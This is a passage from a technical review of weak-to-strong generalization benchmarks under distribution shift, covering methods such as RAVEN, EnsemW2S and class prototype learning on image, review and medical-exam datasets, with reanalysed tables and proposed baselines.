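| FMoW | 76,863 images, 11 years | 19,915 images, 3 years | 22,108 images, 2 years |

Jeon and colleagues trained the supervisors on the training set and split the validation set at random, using 70 per cent to fine-tune the student, 10 per cent to choose settings and 20 per cent to test. On iWildCam, this leaves about 10,500 photographs for the student and 3,000 for the test, all from the same 32 cameras. The strong ceiling trains on gold labels for those 10,500 photographs, while the AlexNet supervisors train on more than ten times as many photographs from other cameras.

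This design does not use the official test sets, although they would make it more informative. Testing the finished iWildCam student on the 48 remaining cameras would require no further training and would show whether it generalizes to cameras that neither it nor its supervisor was trained on.

The datasets also differ in how many distribution shifts they sample. An iWildCam result averages over 32 new cameras, so a single odd one has limited influence. On Camelyon17, the student and the test both use patches from one new hospital, so a method may do well only because that hospital's slides happen to suit it. FMoW covers three new years, but the task is hard for AlexNet, which labels only 26.18 per cent of the images correctly.

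### What plain accuracy leaves out

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) lists the official WILDS metrics as average accuracy for Camelyon17, worst-region accuracy for FMoW and macro F1 for iWildCam. Jeon and colleagues use plain accuracy throughout, which matches the official metric only on Camelyon17.

Macro F1 gives rare species the same weight as common ones. For each species, precision is the share of the model's identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of the species' photographs that the model finds. The F1 score combines the two:

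$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each species. Suppose a test has 90 photographs of deer and 10 of leopards, and a model answers "deer" every time. Its accuracy is 90 per cent, but its F1 score is 0.95 for deer and zero for leopards, so its macro F1 is 0.47.

This matters more for weak-to-strong training than for ordinary training. A supervisor that hardly ever predicts a rare species gives the student almost no labels for it. The student can then become more accurate on the common species while losing the ability to recognize the rare ones, and a table of accuracies would show only the improvement. Some other papers also use accuracy on iWildCam, including *Contextual Vision Transformers for Robust Representation Learning* (2023), but *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance*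 (2023) reports both scores.

On FMoW, the average can hide large differences between regions. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a model scores 55.3 per cent on images from the Americas and 32.8 per cent on images from Africa. Researchers still use the worst-region score, for instance Sudakov and colleagues (2026) in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*. Researchers running a weak-to-strong study could calculate it from predictions they already have. But a fifth of the validation set provides only about 4,000 test images across five regions, so the official test set would give a steadier figure.

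### How RAVEN weights its supervisors

RAVEN (Robust AdaptiVe wEightiNg) is based on an observation by Jeon and colleagues that supervisors trained with different random seeds perform about equally well on familiar images but differ much more on unfamiliar ones. If one supervisor performs better on images from the new cameras, its labels should get more weight. The difficulty is identifying that supervisor without gold labels.

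The method has four steps:

1. **Supervisors.** Researchers train several supervisors, usually three, on the source data with different random seeds. The supervisors stay fixed from then on, and each assigns class probabilities to every fine-tuning image.
2. **Warm-up.** The student trains only on "easy" images, those for which all supervisors give the same top answer. The label is the plain average of their probabilities. This phase takes 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the training, whichever works best on validation data.
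3. **Joint training.** The student now trains on all the images, and the label becomes a weighted average. For each small batch of images, the algorithm makes one update to the student's classifier and one to the weights.
4. **Rescaling.** After each update, the algorithm raises any weight below one millionth to that value and rescales the weights so that they sum to one.

Both updates in the third step reduce the same loss. Let θ<sub>i</sub> be the weight of supervisor i, and let C<sub>i</sub> be the average cross-entropy between that supervisor's labels and the student's predictions, which is low when the two agree. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the loss splits into one term per supervisor:

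$$\text{loss}=\sum_i\theta_i\,C_i$$

The weight update subtracts a small multiple of C<sub>i</sub> from θ<sub>i</sub>. Suppose three equally weighted supervisors have C values of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6. With a step size of 0.1, far larger than any the team used, the update subtracts 0.10, 0.12 and 0.16. After rescaling, the weights are 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28. The weight of the supervisor that agrees most with the student has risen from 0.33 to 0.38, so the next batch of labels will resemble its predictions more closely.

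Without the warm-up, this process could go wrong at the start, because an untrained student would favour whichever supervisor happened to resemble its first guesses. Images that the supervisors agree on are more likely to have correct labels, so they give the student a better starting point.

Jeon and colleagues argue that the supervisor that agrees most with the student should be the most accurate one, assuming that the supervisors' combined prediction usually matches that of the best supervisor. A student that has learned the combined prediction will then agree most with the best supervisor. But if two of three supervisors make the same mistakes on the new images, the student learns those mistakes from the majority, and a more accurate third supervisor can receive less weight.

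The student gave the largest weight to the best supervisor in most runs, and in every run on FMoW. The exceptions on iWildCam and Camelyon17 tended to be runs where the supervisors differed more in accuracy, so the choice between them mattered more. On Camelyon17, the standard deviation of the supervisors' accuracies was 6.91 points in these runs and 3.38 in the others. RAVEN's mean accuracy was still slightly higher than that of students trained by the best supervisor alone (51.97 per cent against 51.66), and researchers can identify that supervisor only with gold labels.

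### Results on familiar and shifted images

All the students in the table are ViT-B/8 models with a newly trained linear classifier, and the single-supervisor methods use AlexNet as the supervisor. Co-supervised learning uses five supervisors on Camelyon17 and seven elsewhere, so Jeon and colleagues also ran RAVEN with the same numbers of supervisors. The means in the last column are recalculated from the three columns before it.

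| Accuracy | ImageNet | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW | Mean of the shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 54.90 | 43.83 | 66.90 | 26.18 | 45.6 |
| Naive training | 66.83 | 46.82 | 67.83 | 25.68 | 46.8 |
| Confidence loss | 68.26 | 47.97 | 68.90 | 24.75 | 47.2 |
| Adaptive confidence loss | 67.88 | 47.92 | 67.85 | 25.57 | 47.1 |
| Bootstrapping | 65.72 | 48.76 | 70.84 | 25.97 | 48.5 |
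| Uniform ensemble, 3 supervisors | 67.11 | 49.38 | 72.18 | 27.54 | 49.7 |
| Bayesian ensemble, 3 supervisors | 49.98 | 49.96 | 68.74 | 25.89 | 48.2 |
| RAVEN, 3 supervisors | 67.90 | 52.79 | 73.67 | 29.46 | 52.0 |
| Co-supervised learning, 5 or 7 | 68.60 | 49.83 | 70.00 | 28.70 | 49.5 |
| RAVEN, 5 or 7 supervisors | 68.35 | 55.46 | 73.45 | 31.85 | 53.6 |
| Strong ceiling | 74.49 | 94.76 | 97.93 | 59.72 | 84.1 |

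RAVEN has the highest accuracy on all three shifted datasets. On ImageNet, co-supervised learning has the highest accuracy, at 68.60 per cent, although Jeon and colleagues describe RAVEN as surpassing the other methods there too. RAVEN with three supervisors is also less accurate on ImageNet than the confidence loss, which needs only one supervisor.

Of the three natural shifts, FMoW is the only one where naive training did worse than its supervisor, by 0.50 percentage points, or about 20 of the 4,000 test images. The other three single-supervisor methods also did worse than the supervisor on FMoW, but all the ensemble methods except the Bayesian one did better.

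Two further experiments used supervisors that differed more than models trained with different random seeds. In the first, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet served together as supervisors, and RAVEN's lead came almost entirely from FMoW, where it scored 24.3 per cent against 19.1 for the next-best method. It led by 0.1 points on Camelyon17 and was 0.3 points behind the Bayesian ensemble on iWildCam. In the second, the supervisors were trained on data from different cameras, hospitals or years. RAVEN tied with the Bayesian ensemble on iWildCam and led the next-best method by 0.4 points on Camelyon17 and 1.6 on FMoW.

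RAVEN's lead also varies with the choice of models. Jeon and colleagues tried four other pairings of image models, with ResNet-18 or SqueezeNet as supervisor and a smaller or larger DINO model as student. RAVEN came first in all four, but its average PGR was only 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points above that of the best rival. In the main experiment, with three supervisors, it was 5.7 points above the uniform ensemble.

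### Bootstrapping moves from last to first

The single-supervisor methods rank differently on ImageNet and the shifted datasets. On ImageNet, the confidence loss scores highest, at 68.26 per cent, and bootstrapping lowest, at 65.72 per cent. Bootstrapping scores highest on all three shifted datasets, with a mean of 48.5 per cent, so choosing a method by its ImageNet score would have ruled out the one that did best on them.

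The reversal comes entirely from bootstrapping. With that method excluded, the order of the means on the shifted datasets is the same as on ImageNet, with the confidence loss first, its adaptive version second and naive training third. The gaps between them are small, however, and on FMoW the confidence loss comes last.

Distribution shift may explain the rise of bootstrapping, but so may the gap between supervisor and ceiling, which is 20 points on ImageNet and 31 to 51 points on the shifted datasets. Bootstrapping is meant to divide a large gap into smaller steps, as it did in chess. If the size of the gap is the reason, the rise has little to do with unfamiliar cameras or hospitals themselves.

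On ImageNet, the final student did worse than one that learned from AlexNet directly, even though its labels came from a mid-sized model, the DINO ResNet-50. That model reached 60.7 per cent from AlexNet's labels in Burns and colleagues' experiment, so its own labels were probably better than AlexNet's. The student was also a DINO model and had learned its features with the same method, which may have made the ResNet-50's mistakes easier to copy than AlexNet's, but no experiment has tested this.

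In the two experiments with more varied supervisors, bootstrapping also had the highest mean of the single-supervisor methods, but it led in only three of the six dataset comparisons. ImageNet-C could help separate the effect of the shift from that of the task, but Jeon and colleagues report results on it only for naive training and RAVEN.

### How large the failures on ImageNet-C are

ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet photographs to which software has added blur, noise, artificial frost and other damage. Researchers often summarise results on it in one number, the mean corruption error, as *CLIP-RD* (2026) does. Jeon and colleagues instead report results for each of 19 corruptions separately, so readers can see which ones stop weak-to-strong training from working. The weak supervisor, AlexNet, was always trained on clean photographs. It then labelled either clean or corrupted photographs,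 and the student, a DINO ResNet-50, was trained and tested on the same kind that AlexNet had labelled.

With the original AlexNet, naive training recovered 74 per cent of the gap on clean photographs. PGR fell to 44 per cent with altered colour saturation, 40 with altered brightness, 20 with elastic distortion and 10 with JPEG compression. It was close to zero for most other corruptions and −9 per cent for glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass.

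Part of this decline comes from wider gaps. The student's raw gain was 5.7 points on clean photographs and slightly higher under the two mildest shifts, at 6.2 with altered saturation and 6.3 with altered brightness. The gain shrank with heavier damage, and it exceeded 2 points only where AlexNet still labelled at least 40 per cent of the photographs correctly.

The experiment's best-known result is that weak-to-strong training was "even infeasible" on 11 of the 19 corruptions, meaning that the student did worse than its supervisor. These are the corruptions for which PGR was negative when averaged over two set-ups. PGR was negative for 6 corruptions with the original AlexNet and for 14 with five AlexNets whose final layers the team had retrained. The comparison for the retrained supervisors includes no clean photographs. The table converts the PGRs into percentage points of accuracy.

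| Corruption | Raw gain, original AlexNet | Raw gain, retrained AlexNets | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | −1.82 | −1.74 | −1.78 |
| Frost | −0.44 | −1.22 | −0.83 |
| Impulse noise | −0.58 | −0.60 | −0.59 |
| Gaussian noise | −0.36 | −0.78 | −0.57 |
| Shot noise | −0.50 | −0.64 | −0.57 |
| Zoom blur | 0.22 | −1.36 | −0.57 |
| Motion blur | 0.36 | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Speckle noise | −0.08 | −0.42 | −0.25 |
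| Snow | 0.42 | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Spatter | 0.76 | −0.84 | −0.04 |
| Fog | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

Only glass blur lowered the student's accuracy by more than one point on average. For snow and spatter, the changes in the two set-ups have opposite signs and almost cancel out. Fog seems to be in the list by mistake, because its printed PGR with the retrained supervisors is −2.75 even though accuracy rose from 13.92 to 14.04 per cent. A PGR calculated from the printed accuracies would be slightly positive, which would reduce the count from 11 to 10.

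A "failure" in this experiment usually means that the student was about as inaccurate as its supervisor. Under Gaussian noise, for example, the original AlexNet classified 5 per cent of the photographs correctly, while the ceiling, which used the same features as the student but was trained on gold labels, classified 40 per cent correctly. The student scored about a third of a point below AlexNet, but this small loss matters less than its failure to recover any of the 35 points between AlexNet and the ceiling.

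RAVEN's gains on ImageNet-C are of a similar size. It fell below the supervisors on only two corruptions, frost and glass blur, whereas naive training did so on 14, as measured by PGR. But on 14 of the 17 corruptions where RAVEN beat the supervisors, it gained less than one percentage point. Under Gaussian noise, for example, accuracy rose from 4.68 to 4.90 per cent. Gains were about 5 points only when saturation or brightness was altered.

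ImageNet-C also grades each corruption by severity, so it can be used to test methods at several strengths of shift. However, its results may not carry over to natural shifts. Koh and colleagues cite models that were robust to image corruptions but not to a change of dataset, and a method that improved robustness on a standard image benchmark but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

### DomainNet and the CLIP study

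DomainNet contains images of the same 345 categories in six styles, which makes it well suited to experiments with a distribution shift. Liu and Alahi used the styles to create specialist supervisors for co-supervised learning, with clip art, quick drawings and sketches in one group and infographics, paintings and photographs in the other. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (Li, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) treated each style as a separate task and used the same style for the supervisor, student and test. It therefore contains six tests without a distribution shift.

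The student was CLIP, which places images and text in a shared space. The team's method, class prototype learning (CPL), gives each category one vector in this space. Each vector starts as CLIP's representation of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". The student assigns an image to the category with the nearest vector. Training adjusts only these vectors, so that the student's predictions approach the supervisor's probabilities, and leaves the rest of CLIP fixed.

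The table lists the styles in order of the supervisor's accuracy. Naive training here means training a linear classifier on CLIP's image features with cross-entropy, and the confidence loss uses the same classifier. The best rival is whichever of eight other methods did best on each style.

| Style | Supervisor | Naive training | Confidence loss | Best rival | CPL | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
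| Photographs | 85.10 | 82.69 | 84.00 | 84.00 | 85.41 | 85.34 |
| Paintings | 67.90 | 64.90 | 66.92 | 68.61 | 71.80 | 72.24 |
| Clip art | 67.15 | 66.97 | 67.41 | 70.69 | 73.10 | 74.27 |
| Sketches | 52.26 | 55.28 | 56.79 | 60.18 | 64.01 | 66.64 |
| Quick drawings | 46.70 | 45.59 | 30.59 | 48.15 | 47.96 | 49.92 |
| Infographics | 31.71 | 30.55 | 18.37 | 36.03 | 46.14 | 50.84 |

The confidence loss beat naive training on the four styles with the most accurate supervisors. On the other two, where the supervisor was wrong more than half the time, it was 12 and 15 points worse. The student, categories and methods were the same for every style, and none involved a distribution shift. Lang and colleagues found a similar pattern on BoolQ, where the confidence loss fell behind naive training only with the weaker supervisor. The pattern is relevant to the shifted benchmarks because the FMoW supervisor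 is right on only 26 per cent of images, and the confidence loss also comes last there. But it does not always hold, since the confidence loss beat naive training on iWildCam with a supervisor that was only 44 per cent accurate.

CPL did best on five of the six styles, and its mean of 64.74 per cent was 3.67 points above the best rival's. Its largest gain over the supervisor was 14.43 points, on infographics. On photographs it gained 0.31 points, but the ceiling was 0.24 points above the supervisor, so its PGR would be 129 per cent. All eight rivals scored below the supervisor on photographs.

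CPL's accuracy seems to depend surprisingly little on the weak labels. When Li and colleagues tried five different supervisors on clip art, the supervisors' accuracy ranged from 51.33 to 69.47 per cent, but the CPL students all scored between 71.84 and 72.47. Much of the students' accuracy probably comes from the category names, which give CLIP a usable classifier before it has seen any weak labels. If so, CPL might also stay accurate when a distribution shift makes the supervisor worse, as long as CLIP handles the new kind of image well. CPL led on every style except quick drawings, on which the team notes that CLIP does poorly without training.

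Researchers could test this prediction on DomainNet by training two matched supervisors, one on photographs and one on sketches, and having both label the same new sketches. They could run a similar experiment on ImageNet using ImageNet-Sketch, which *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses to test how well models recognise objects by shape when most of the colour and texture is missing.

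## Text benchmarks and what they have shown

Weak-to-strong research began with text, and its first benchmarks contained no distribution shift. Later studies added a shift by changing the difficulty of the questions, the people who wrote the text, or the exam the questions came from.

### The 22 datasets of the original study

The language datasets that Burns and colleagues used fall roughly into six groups:

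| Kind of task | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Questions about a passage or dialogue | BoolQ, CosmosQA, DREAM, MultiRC, QuAIL |
| Everyday common sense | HellaSwag, MCTACO, PIQA, Social IQa |
| Science questions | OpenBookQA, QuaRTz, SciQ |
| Moral judgement | Four parts of ETHICS (justice, deontology, virtue, utilitarianism) |
| Grammar, word meaning and inference | ANLI, CoLA, PAWS, WiC |
| Positive or negative sentiment | SST-2, Twitter Sentiment |

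Burns and colleagues turned every task into yes-or-no classification. For multiple-choice questions, each example paired the question with one candidate answer, and the model judged whether that answer was right. A question about which gas plants absorb could become two examples, one with "carbon dioxide" (yes) and one with "oxygen" (no). They kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers per question. If one class made up more than 55 per cent of a dataset, they randomly dropped examples from it until the classes were equal. Guessing therefore scores 50 per cent on all 22 datasets.

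The conversion also changes the task. A model can rank the right answer above the wrong one and still answer "yes" to both, so a score on yes-or-no SciQ isn't comparable with a score on the original multiple-choice questions.

Each dataset measures only in-distribution gain, because the supervisor's half, the student's half and the test set share the same sources, format and balance of answers. Results on 22 datasets show that the effect isn't peculiar to one task, but not how a student trained on one kind of text performs on another. Two of the datasets could be used to test this. SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews and Twitter Sentiment consists of tweets, so researchers could train a student on weak labels for one and test it on the other.

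Readers also can't check which kinds of task gained most, because the team replaced the dataset names in its plots with randomly ordered numbers for confidentiality.

The most striking result in 2023 was that students beat their supervisors in virtually every setting. On the language tasks, much larger students trained by even the weakest supervisors recovered more than a fifth of the performance gap. Experiments with smaller, openly available models have given less consistent results. On QuaRTz, for instance, some naive students have scored below their supervisors.

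### Splitting the same questions into easy and hard

The QuaRTz results come from Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, who proposed an ensemble method of the same name and tested it with and without a shift in difficulty. The method adapts AdaBoost, a classic technique in which each new model concentrates on the mistakes of the earlier ones:

1. Researchers fine-tune a small model on gold-labelled questions.
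2. They find the answer tokens that it predicts wrongly and give those tokens more weight.
3. They train another small model on tokens sampled according to these weights, and repeat this for up to five rounds.
4. The small models answer each new question together, one token at a time, by a weighted vote. On multiple-choice questions, the option closest to their joint answer becomes the weak label.

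A model's vote depends on its own weighted error rate ε and on the error rate ε<sub>pre</sub> of the pretrained model before any fine-tuning. The printed formula simplifies to

$$\alpha=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}+\log\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{pre}}}{1-\varepsilon_{\text{pre}}}$$

A model's vote is positive only if it makes fewer errors than the pretrained model. If the pretrained model gets 60 per cent of tokens wrong, a model that gets 50 per cent wrong has a vote of 0.41, and one that gets 40 per cent wrong has a vote of 0.81.

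In one experiment, Agrawal and colleagues used 15 pairs of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One arm splits QuaRTz at random. In the other, the supervisor trains on easy questions and labels hard ones, and all models are tested on hard questions. The shift thus affects the supervisor, as in the RAVEN experiments. In nine pairs, the supervisor scores about 50 per cent, which is chance on QuaRTz's two-option questions. The table averages the paper's results for the other six pairs.

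| Mean accuracy over six pairs | Random split | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|
| Single supervisor, on the test | 61.83 | 53.58 |
| Single supervisor, on the questions it labelled | 58.53 | 55.05 |
| Naive student | 59.45 | 56.03 |
| EnsemW2S student | 61.29 | 56.73 |
| Strong ceiling | 70.21 | 67.40 |

The naive students scored 2.4 points below their supervisors without a shift (the random arm) and 2.4 points above them with one (the easy-to-hard arm). This does not show that naive training works better under a shift, because the accuracy of the labels relative to the supervisors' test scores also differed between the arms. In the random arm, the supervisors were 3.3 points less accurate on the questions they labelled than on the test, so the two sets were not equally difficult. Training on these less accurate labels may explain part of the students' loss. In the easy-to-hard arm, the supervisors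 were slightly more accurate on the questions they labelled than on the test.

Comparing the two kinds of student is safer because both are scored on the same test. EnsemW2S beat naive training by 1.84 points on the random split and by less than half as much, 0.71 points, on the easy-to-hard split.

In all six easy-to-hard pairs, the ensemble labelled the hard questions less accurately than the single supervisor, by 1.2 points on average, yet its student outperformed the single supervisor's student in five. More accurate labels therefore cannot explain the advantage that remained. The ensemble's mistakes may have been harder to copy, or the small differences may be due to chance.

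EnsemW2S's advantage over naive training shrinks similarly on SciQ, where the team used Burns and colleagues' code and yes-or-no format. The average improvement was 6.52 per cent with random splits and 3 per cent with easy-to-hard splits.

### Larger models and a second mathematics test

The team's main experiment used Qwen models with 3 billion parameters as supervisors and one with 7 billion as the student. The datasets were QuaRTz, ARC (school science questions) and Math-MC (multiple-choice mathematics). In a further test, models trained on Math-MC answered mathematics questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. This data was unfamiliar to the student too.

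These students trained on both the weak labels and the gold-labelled questions used to train the supervisor. The second column of figures shows the student's performance when trained on those gold labels alone.

| Test | Single supervisor | Student, gold labels only | Student, one supervisor | Student, EnsemW2S | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, random split | 54.02 | 56.04 | 56.74 | 58.70 | 59.39 |
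| ARC, easy to hard | 43.00 | 45.42 | 45.39 | 46.67 | 51.19 |
| QuaRTz, random split | 81.25 | 83.47 | 84.95 | 88.10 | 88.78 |
| QuaRTz, easy to hard | 80.99 | 82.48 | 83.29 | 85.71 | 87.50 |
| Math-MC, random split | 61.74 | 62.90 | 62.90 | 65.00 | 65.87 |
| Math-MC, easy to hard | 33.00 | 49.00 | 55.86 | 59.74 | 60.91 |
| Math-MC to MMLU, elementary | 71.43 | 73.57 | 73.91 | 76.19 | 75.66 |
| Math-MC to MMLU, high school | 50.00 | 52.18 | 52.59 | 53.70 | 54.00 |
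| Math-MC to MMLU, college | 33.00 | 44.00 | 46.00 | 47.00 | 47.50 |

In every row, the gold labels alone account for at least 60 per cent of the gain made by the student with one supervisor. On hard ARC questions, adding that supervisor's labels made almost no difference (45.39 per cent against 45.42). A PGR calculated from these figures would therefore attribute to weak supervision gains that come mostly from giving a larger model the gold labels, and it wouldn't be comparable with a PGR for students that had only weak labels.

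The student trained on EnsemW2S's labels beat the student trained with one supervisor on every test. When the questions became harder, its lead fell from 1.96 to 1.28 points on ARC and from 3.15 to 2.42 on QuaRTz, but rose from 2.10 to 3.88 on Math-MC. (The paper's text gives 1.17 instead of 3.88, but 1.17 is the student's distance from the ceiling.) On the three MMLU tests, the lead was between 1.00 and 2.28 points.

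On the random splits, the EnsemW2S student's lead seems to come from better labels rather than better use of them. On ARC, it was 1.66 points more accurate than the ensemble that supervised it, while the student with a single supervisor was 2.72 points more accurate than that supervisor. The EnsemW2S student also gained less over its supervisor on QuaRTz and Math-MC. On all three datasets, the ensemble of small models alone was slightly more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter student with a single supervisor.

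### Amazon reviews by unfamiliar reviewers

Amazon-WILDS, from the same collection as iWildCam, contains 539,502 product reviews. A model has to use the text to predict the reviewer's rating, from one to five stars. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the official test set has 100,050 reviews by 1,334 others, according to *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025).

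A strict reviewer may give three stars with the same words a generous one uses for five, so part of the shift is a change in the correct rating for the same text. The 2025 paper gave its model 20 other reviews by the same person, which provide some information about that person's standards, and accuracy improved.

A model may also be much more accurate for some reviewers than for others, so Koh and colleagues rank reviewers by the model's accuracy on their reviews and use the accuracy at the 10th percentile as the official metric. The test set has an average of 75 reviews per person, so a single review typically changes one person's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

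Jeon and colleagues instead report plain accuracy over all reviews. For the shifted arm, they divided the official validation set, which also comes from unfamiliar reviewers, in the same proportions as the image datasets. If they again split it item by item, most reviewers would appear in both the student's training data and the test, so only the supervisor would be tested on unfamiliar reviewers. The official metric would also be noisy on this test, which keeps only a fifth of the reviews, or about 15 for someone who wrote 75.

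In the results below, "best rival" means the highest-scoring of the seven other methods, which include naive training. RAVEN and the other ensemble methods used three supervisors.

| Reviewers | Supervisor and student | Supervisor | Naive | Best rival | RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Llama 1B, Llama 8B | 69.74 | 70.23 | 70.33 (uniform ensemble) | 70.44 | 71.33 |
| Familiar | Qwen 0.5B, Qwen 7B | 67.71 | 68.61 | 68.61 (naive) | 68.94 | 69.42 |
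| Unfamiliar | Llama 1B, Llama 8B | 68.17 | 68.60 | 69.95 (co-supervised) | 71.14 | 72.15 |
| Unfamiliar | Qwen 0.5B, Qwen 7B | 66.34 | 67.69 | 67.79 (bootstrapping) | 70.15 | 70.78 |
| Unfamiliar | Qwen 0.5B, Qwen 14B | 66.34 | 70.97 | 70.98 (co-supervised) | 71.34 | 75.66 |

The shift is mild. The Llama supervisor was only 1.57 points less accurate on unfamiliar reviewers and the Qwen supervisor 1.37, whereas image corruptions could lower AlexNet's accuracy by more than 40 points. These results therefore can't show how a method performs when a supervisor labels unfamiliar text very poorly.

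From in-distribution to shifted data, RAVEN's lead over the best competing method grew from 0.11 to 1.19 points with the Llama models and from 0.33 to 2.36 points with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. This is what one would expect from a method designed for shifted data, although the larger fine-tuning set used in the shifted tests may have contributed.

With the larger Qwen student, RAVEN's lead over naive training shrank to 0.36 points. Naive training with 14 billion parameters reached 70.97 per cent, more than RAVEN achieved with 7 billion. For someone able to train the larger student, using it would have improved the result more than switching from naive training to RAVEN.

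RAVEN is meant to favour the better supervisors, but on the shifted reviews they seem to have been almost equally accurate. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.02 points for Llama and 0.06 for Qwen, against 6.63 on iWildCam. Even if these figures describe averages over several supervisors, the best one can hardly have been much better than the rest, so choosing it is unlikely to explain RAVEN's lead of more than 2.5 points over the uniform ensemble. The warm-up on examples where all supervisors agree may have contributed more. Jeon and colleagues tested RAVEN's components separately on images, and the same test on the reviews would show whether it did.

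Another set of text experiments used GPT-2 as the supervisor. Averaged over the classification tasks, RAVEN had a higher PGR than the best competing method for all four students. The difference was 4.3 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama student but only 0.3 to 0.9 points for the other three.

### From Indian to American medical examinations

In Jeon and colleagues' other text benchmark, the supervisor is the half-billion-parameter Qwen model. It trains on MedMCQA, which contains questions from Indian medical exams, and then labels MedQA, which contains questions from American ones. The students are two sizes of Meditron, a language model with additional pretraining on medical text.

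| Student | Supervisor | Naive | Best rival | RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron 7B | 25.70 | 26.00 | 26.30 (confidence loss) | 26.50 | 27.60 |
| Meditron 70B | 25.70 | 27.57 | 27.57 (naive) | 27.73 | 36.37 |

MedQA exists in versions with four and five answer options, and Jeon and colleagues do not say which they used. With four options, guessing scores 25 per cent, so the supervisor would be 0.7 points above chance and the smaller student's ceiling would be 2.6 points above it. With five options, those margins would be 5.7 and 7.6 points. The four-option version seems more likely because MedMCQA questions also have four options, and in that case the weak labels were almost random.

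The row for the smaller student provides very little evidence in either case. Its ceiling, trained on gold labels, scored only 1.90 points above the supervisor, so there was hardly any ability for a weak-to-strong method to bring out. RAVEN's PGR is 42.6 per cent and the confidence loss's is 30.5, but the two students differ by only 0.2 points of accuracy, or two questions in a thousand.

The larger Meditron model has a more useful gap of 10.67 points. Naive training recovered 17.5 per cent of it and RAVEN recovered 19.0 per cent, a difference of 0.16 points in accuracy. All the other methods scored below naive training. These results suggest that no method recovered much of the gap, and they are not a good reason to prefer RAVEN to naive training.

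These results don't show that the change of exam caused the difficulty, because the team didn't run a matching experiment with a supervisor trained on American questions. A half-billion-parameter model might do almost as badly on MedQA even after training on MedQA itself.

### Shifts in text that remain untested

None of these studies tests a supervisor that labels text in a language rare in its training data, or text about events that happened after that data was collected. A change of language would be a much harder test than a change of reviewer, and researchers could control the size of the shift by varying how much of the new language they include in the supervisor's training data.

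The text benchmarks also don't test changes in the mix of groups, since Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on images. A text version would need gold labels and group labels for a balanced test set, and the reviewer identities in Amazon-WILDS could serve as the groups.

In nearly all the text benchmarks, the model chooses among a few given answers. The exceptions that include a distribution shift are preference experiments. In one by Jeon and colleagues, supervisors trained on judgements of summaries rated conversational replies, and RAVEN's win rate was 70.37 per cent, against 68.18 per cent for the next-best method. Long answers that contain both correct and incorrect steps would test something else, because a supervisor could be reliable about some parts and not others.

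The supervisor's standards may also change while it is labelling. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026), whose experiments are in biology, notes that researchers rarely test weak-supervision methods under this kind of drift. Text annotators, for example, might become stricter over time, so that early and late labels follow different rules.

The easiest missing test is to evaluate the trained Amazon students on the official test set. Jeon and colleagues left that set unused, as they did with the images, because it differs from the validation set. But a test of the student's own robustness requires that difference.

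## Baselines and equal resources

The rankings on the image and text benchmarks mostly compare students with one another, so they don't show whether a student needed its weak supervisor, or its method's special features, to reach its score. To find out, researchers have to score other models on the same test and give competing methods the same resources.

### What each comparator rules out

| Comparator | Rival explanation it tests |
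|---|---|
| The weak supervisor | The student has only copied its supervisor |
| The weak models' combined vote | Combining several sets of labels produced the gain, without the strong model |
| Naive training | Any student of this size would have gained as much |
| The strong model without weak labels | The strong model could already do the task |
| The strong model trained on the supervisor's gold labels | The weak supervisor was an unnecessary detour |
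| Generic methods for noisy labels or domain adaptation | An older method would have done as well |
| The strong ceiling | None, but it shows how much the student could still have gained |

Jeon and colleagues report the supervisors' mean accuracy and results for naive training and the ceiling. They do not report results for the supervisors' combined vote, the strong model without weak labels, or the strong model trained on the source data.

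Evaluators need to measure the accuracy of the combined vote because they cannot infer it from the supervisors' individual scores. Cui and colleagues used five small language models from different families as supervisors for science questions, and found that pairs of them gave the same answer on about 75 per cent of the test. The team takes this as a sign that the models complement each other, but the agreement is higher than independent errors would produce. Each model was right about 71 per cent of the time, and two such models with independent errors would agree on only 59 per cent of yes-or-no questions. At 75 per cent agreement, both are wrong on roughly 16 per cent of questions, about twice the share expected with independent errors. A vote would therefore correct fewer mistakes than the variety of models suggests.

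For a language model, the baseline without weak labels can be zero-shot, where the model simply answers the question, or few-shot, where the prompt also contains a few worked examples. This baseline matters most for methods that rely on the strong model's own knowledge. The selective method of Lang and colleagues uses the student's own answers wherever it can, so an obvious comparison is with the strong model answering every question itself, but their main results do not include it. The baseline also matters for the medical exams in the RAVEN experiments, where the weak labels were probably almost random. The Meditron students may have known more before training on those labels than after.

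The DINO students in the main image experiments have no zero-shot arm, because DINO learned from images without category names.

Generic methods deserve a place because weak-to-strong training did not invent the problem of learning from bad labels. Cui and colleagues include one such method, FlyingSquid, which estimates how accurate several labellers are without any gold labels. The idea is easiest to see with three labellers of yes-or-no questions who are better than chance and make independent errors. Let a<sub>i</sub> be twice the accuracy of labeller i, minus one, and let e<sub>ij</sub> be twice the rate at which labellers i and j agree, minus one. Then e<sub>ij</sub> = a<sub>i</sub>a<sub>j</sub>, so

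$$a_1=\sqrt{\frac{e_{12}\,e_{13}}{e_{23}}}$$

Suppose the first labeller agrees with the second on 62 per cent of questions and with the third on 56 per cent, while the second and third agree on 54 per cent. The formula gives a<sub>1</sub> = √(0.24 × 0.12 ÷ 0.08) = 0.6, so the first labeller is right 80 per cent of the time. Shared errors complicate the calculation, and FlyingSquid is also designed to estimate them.

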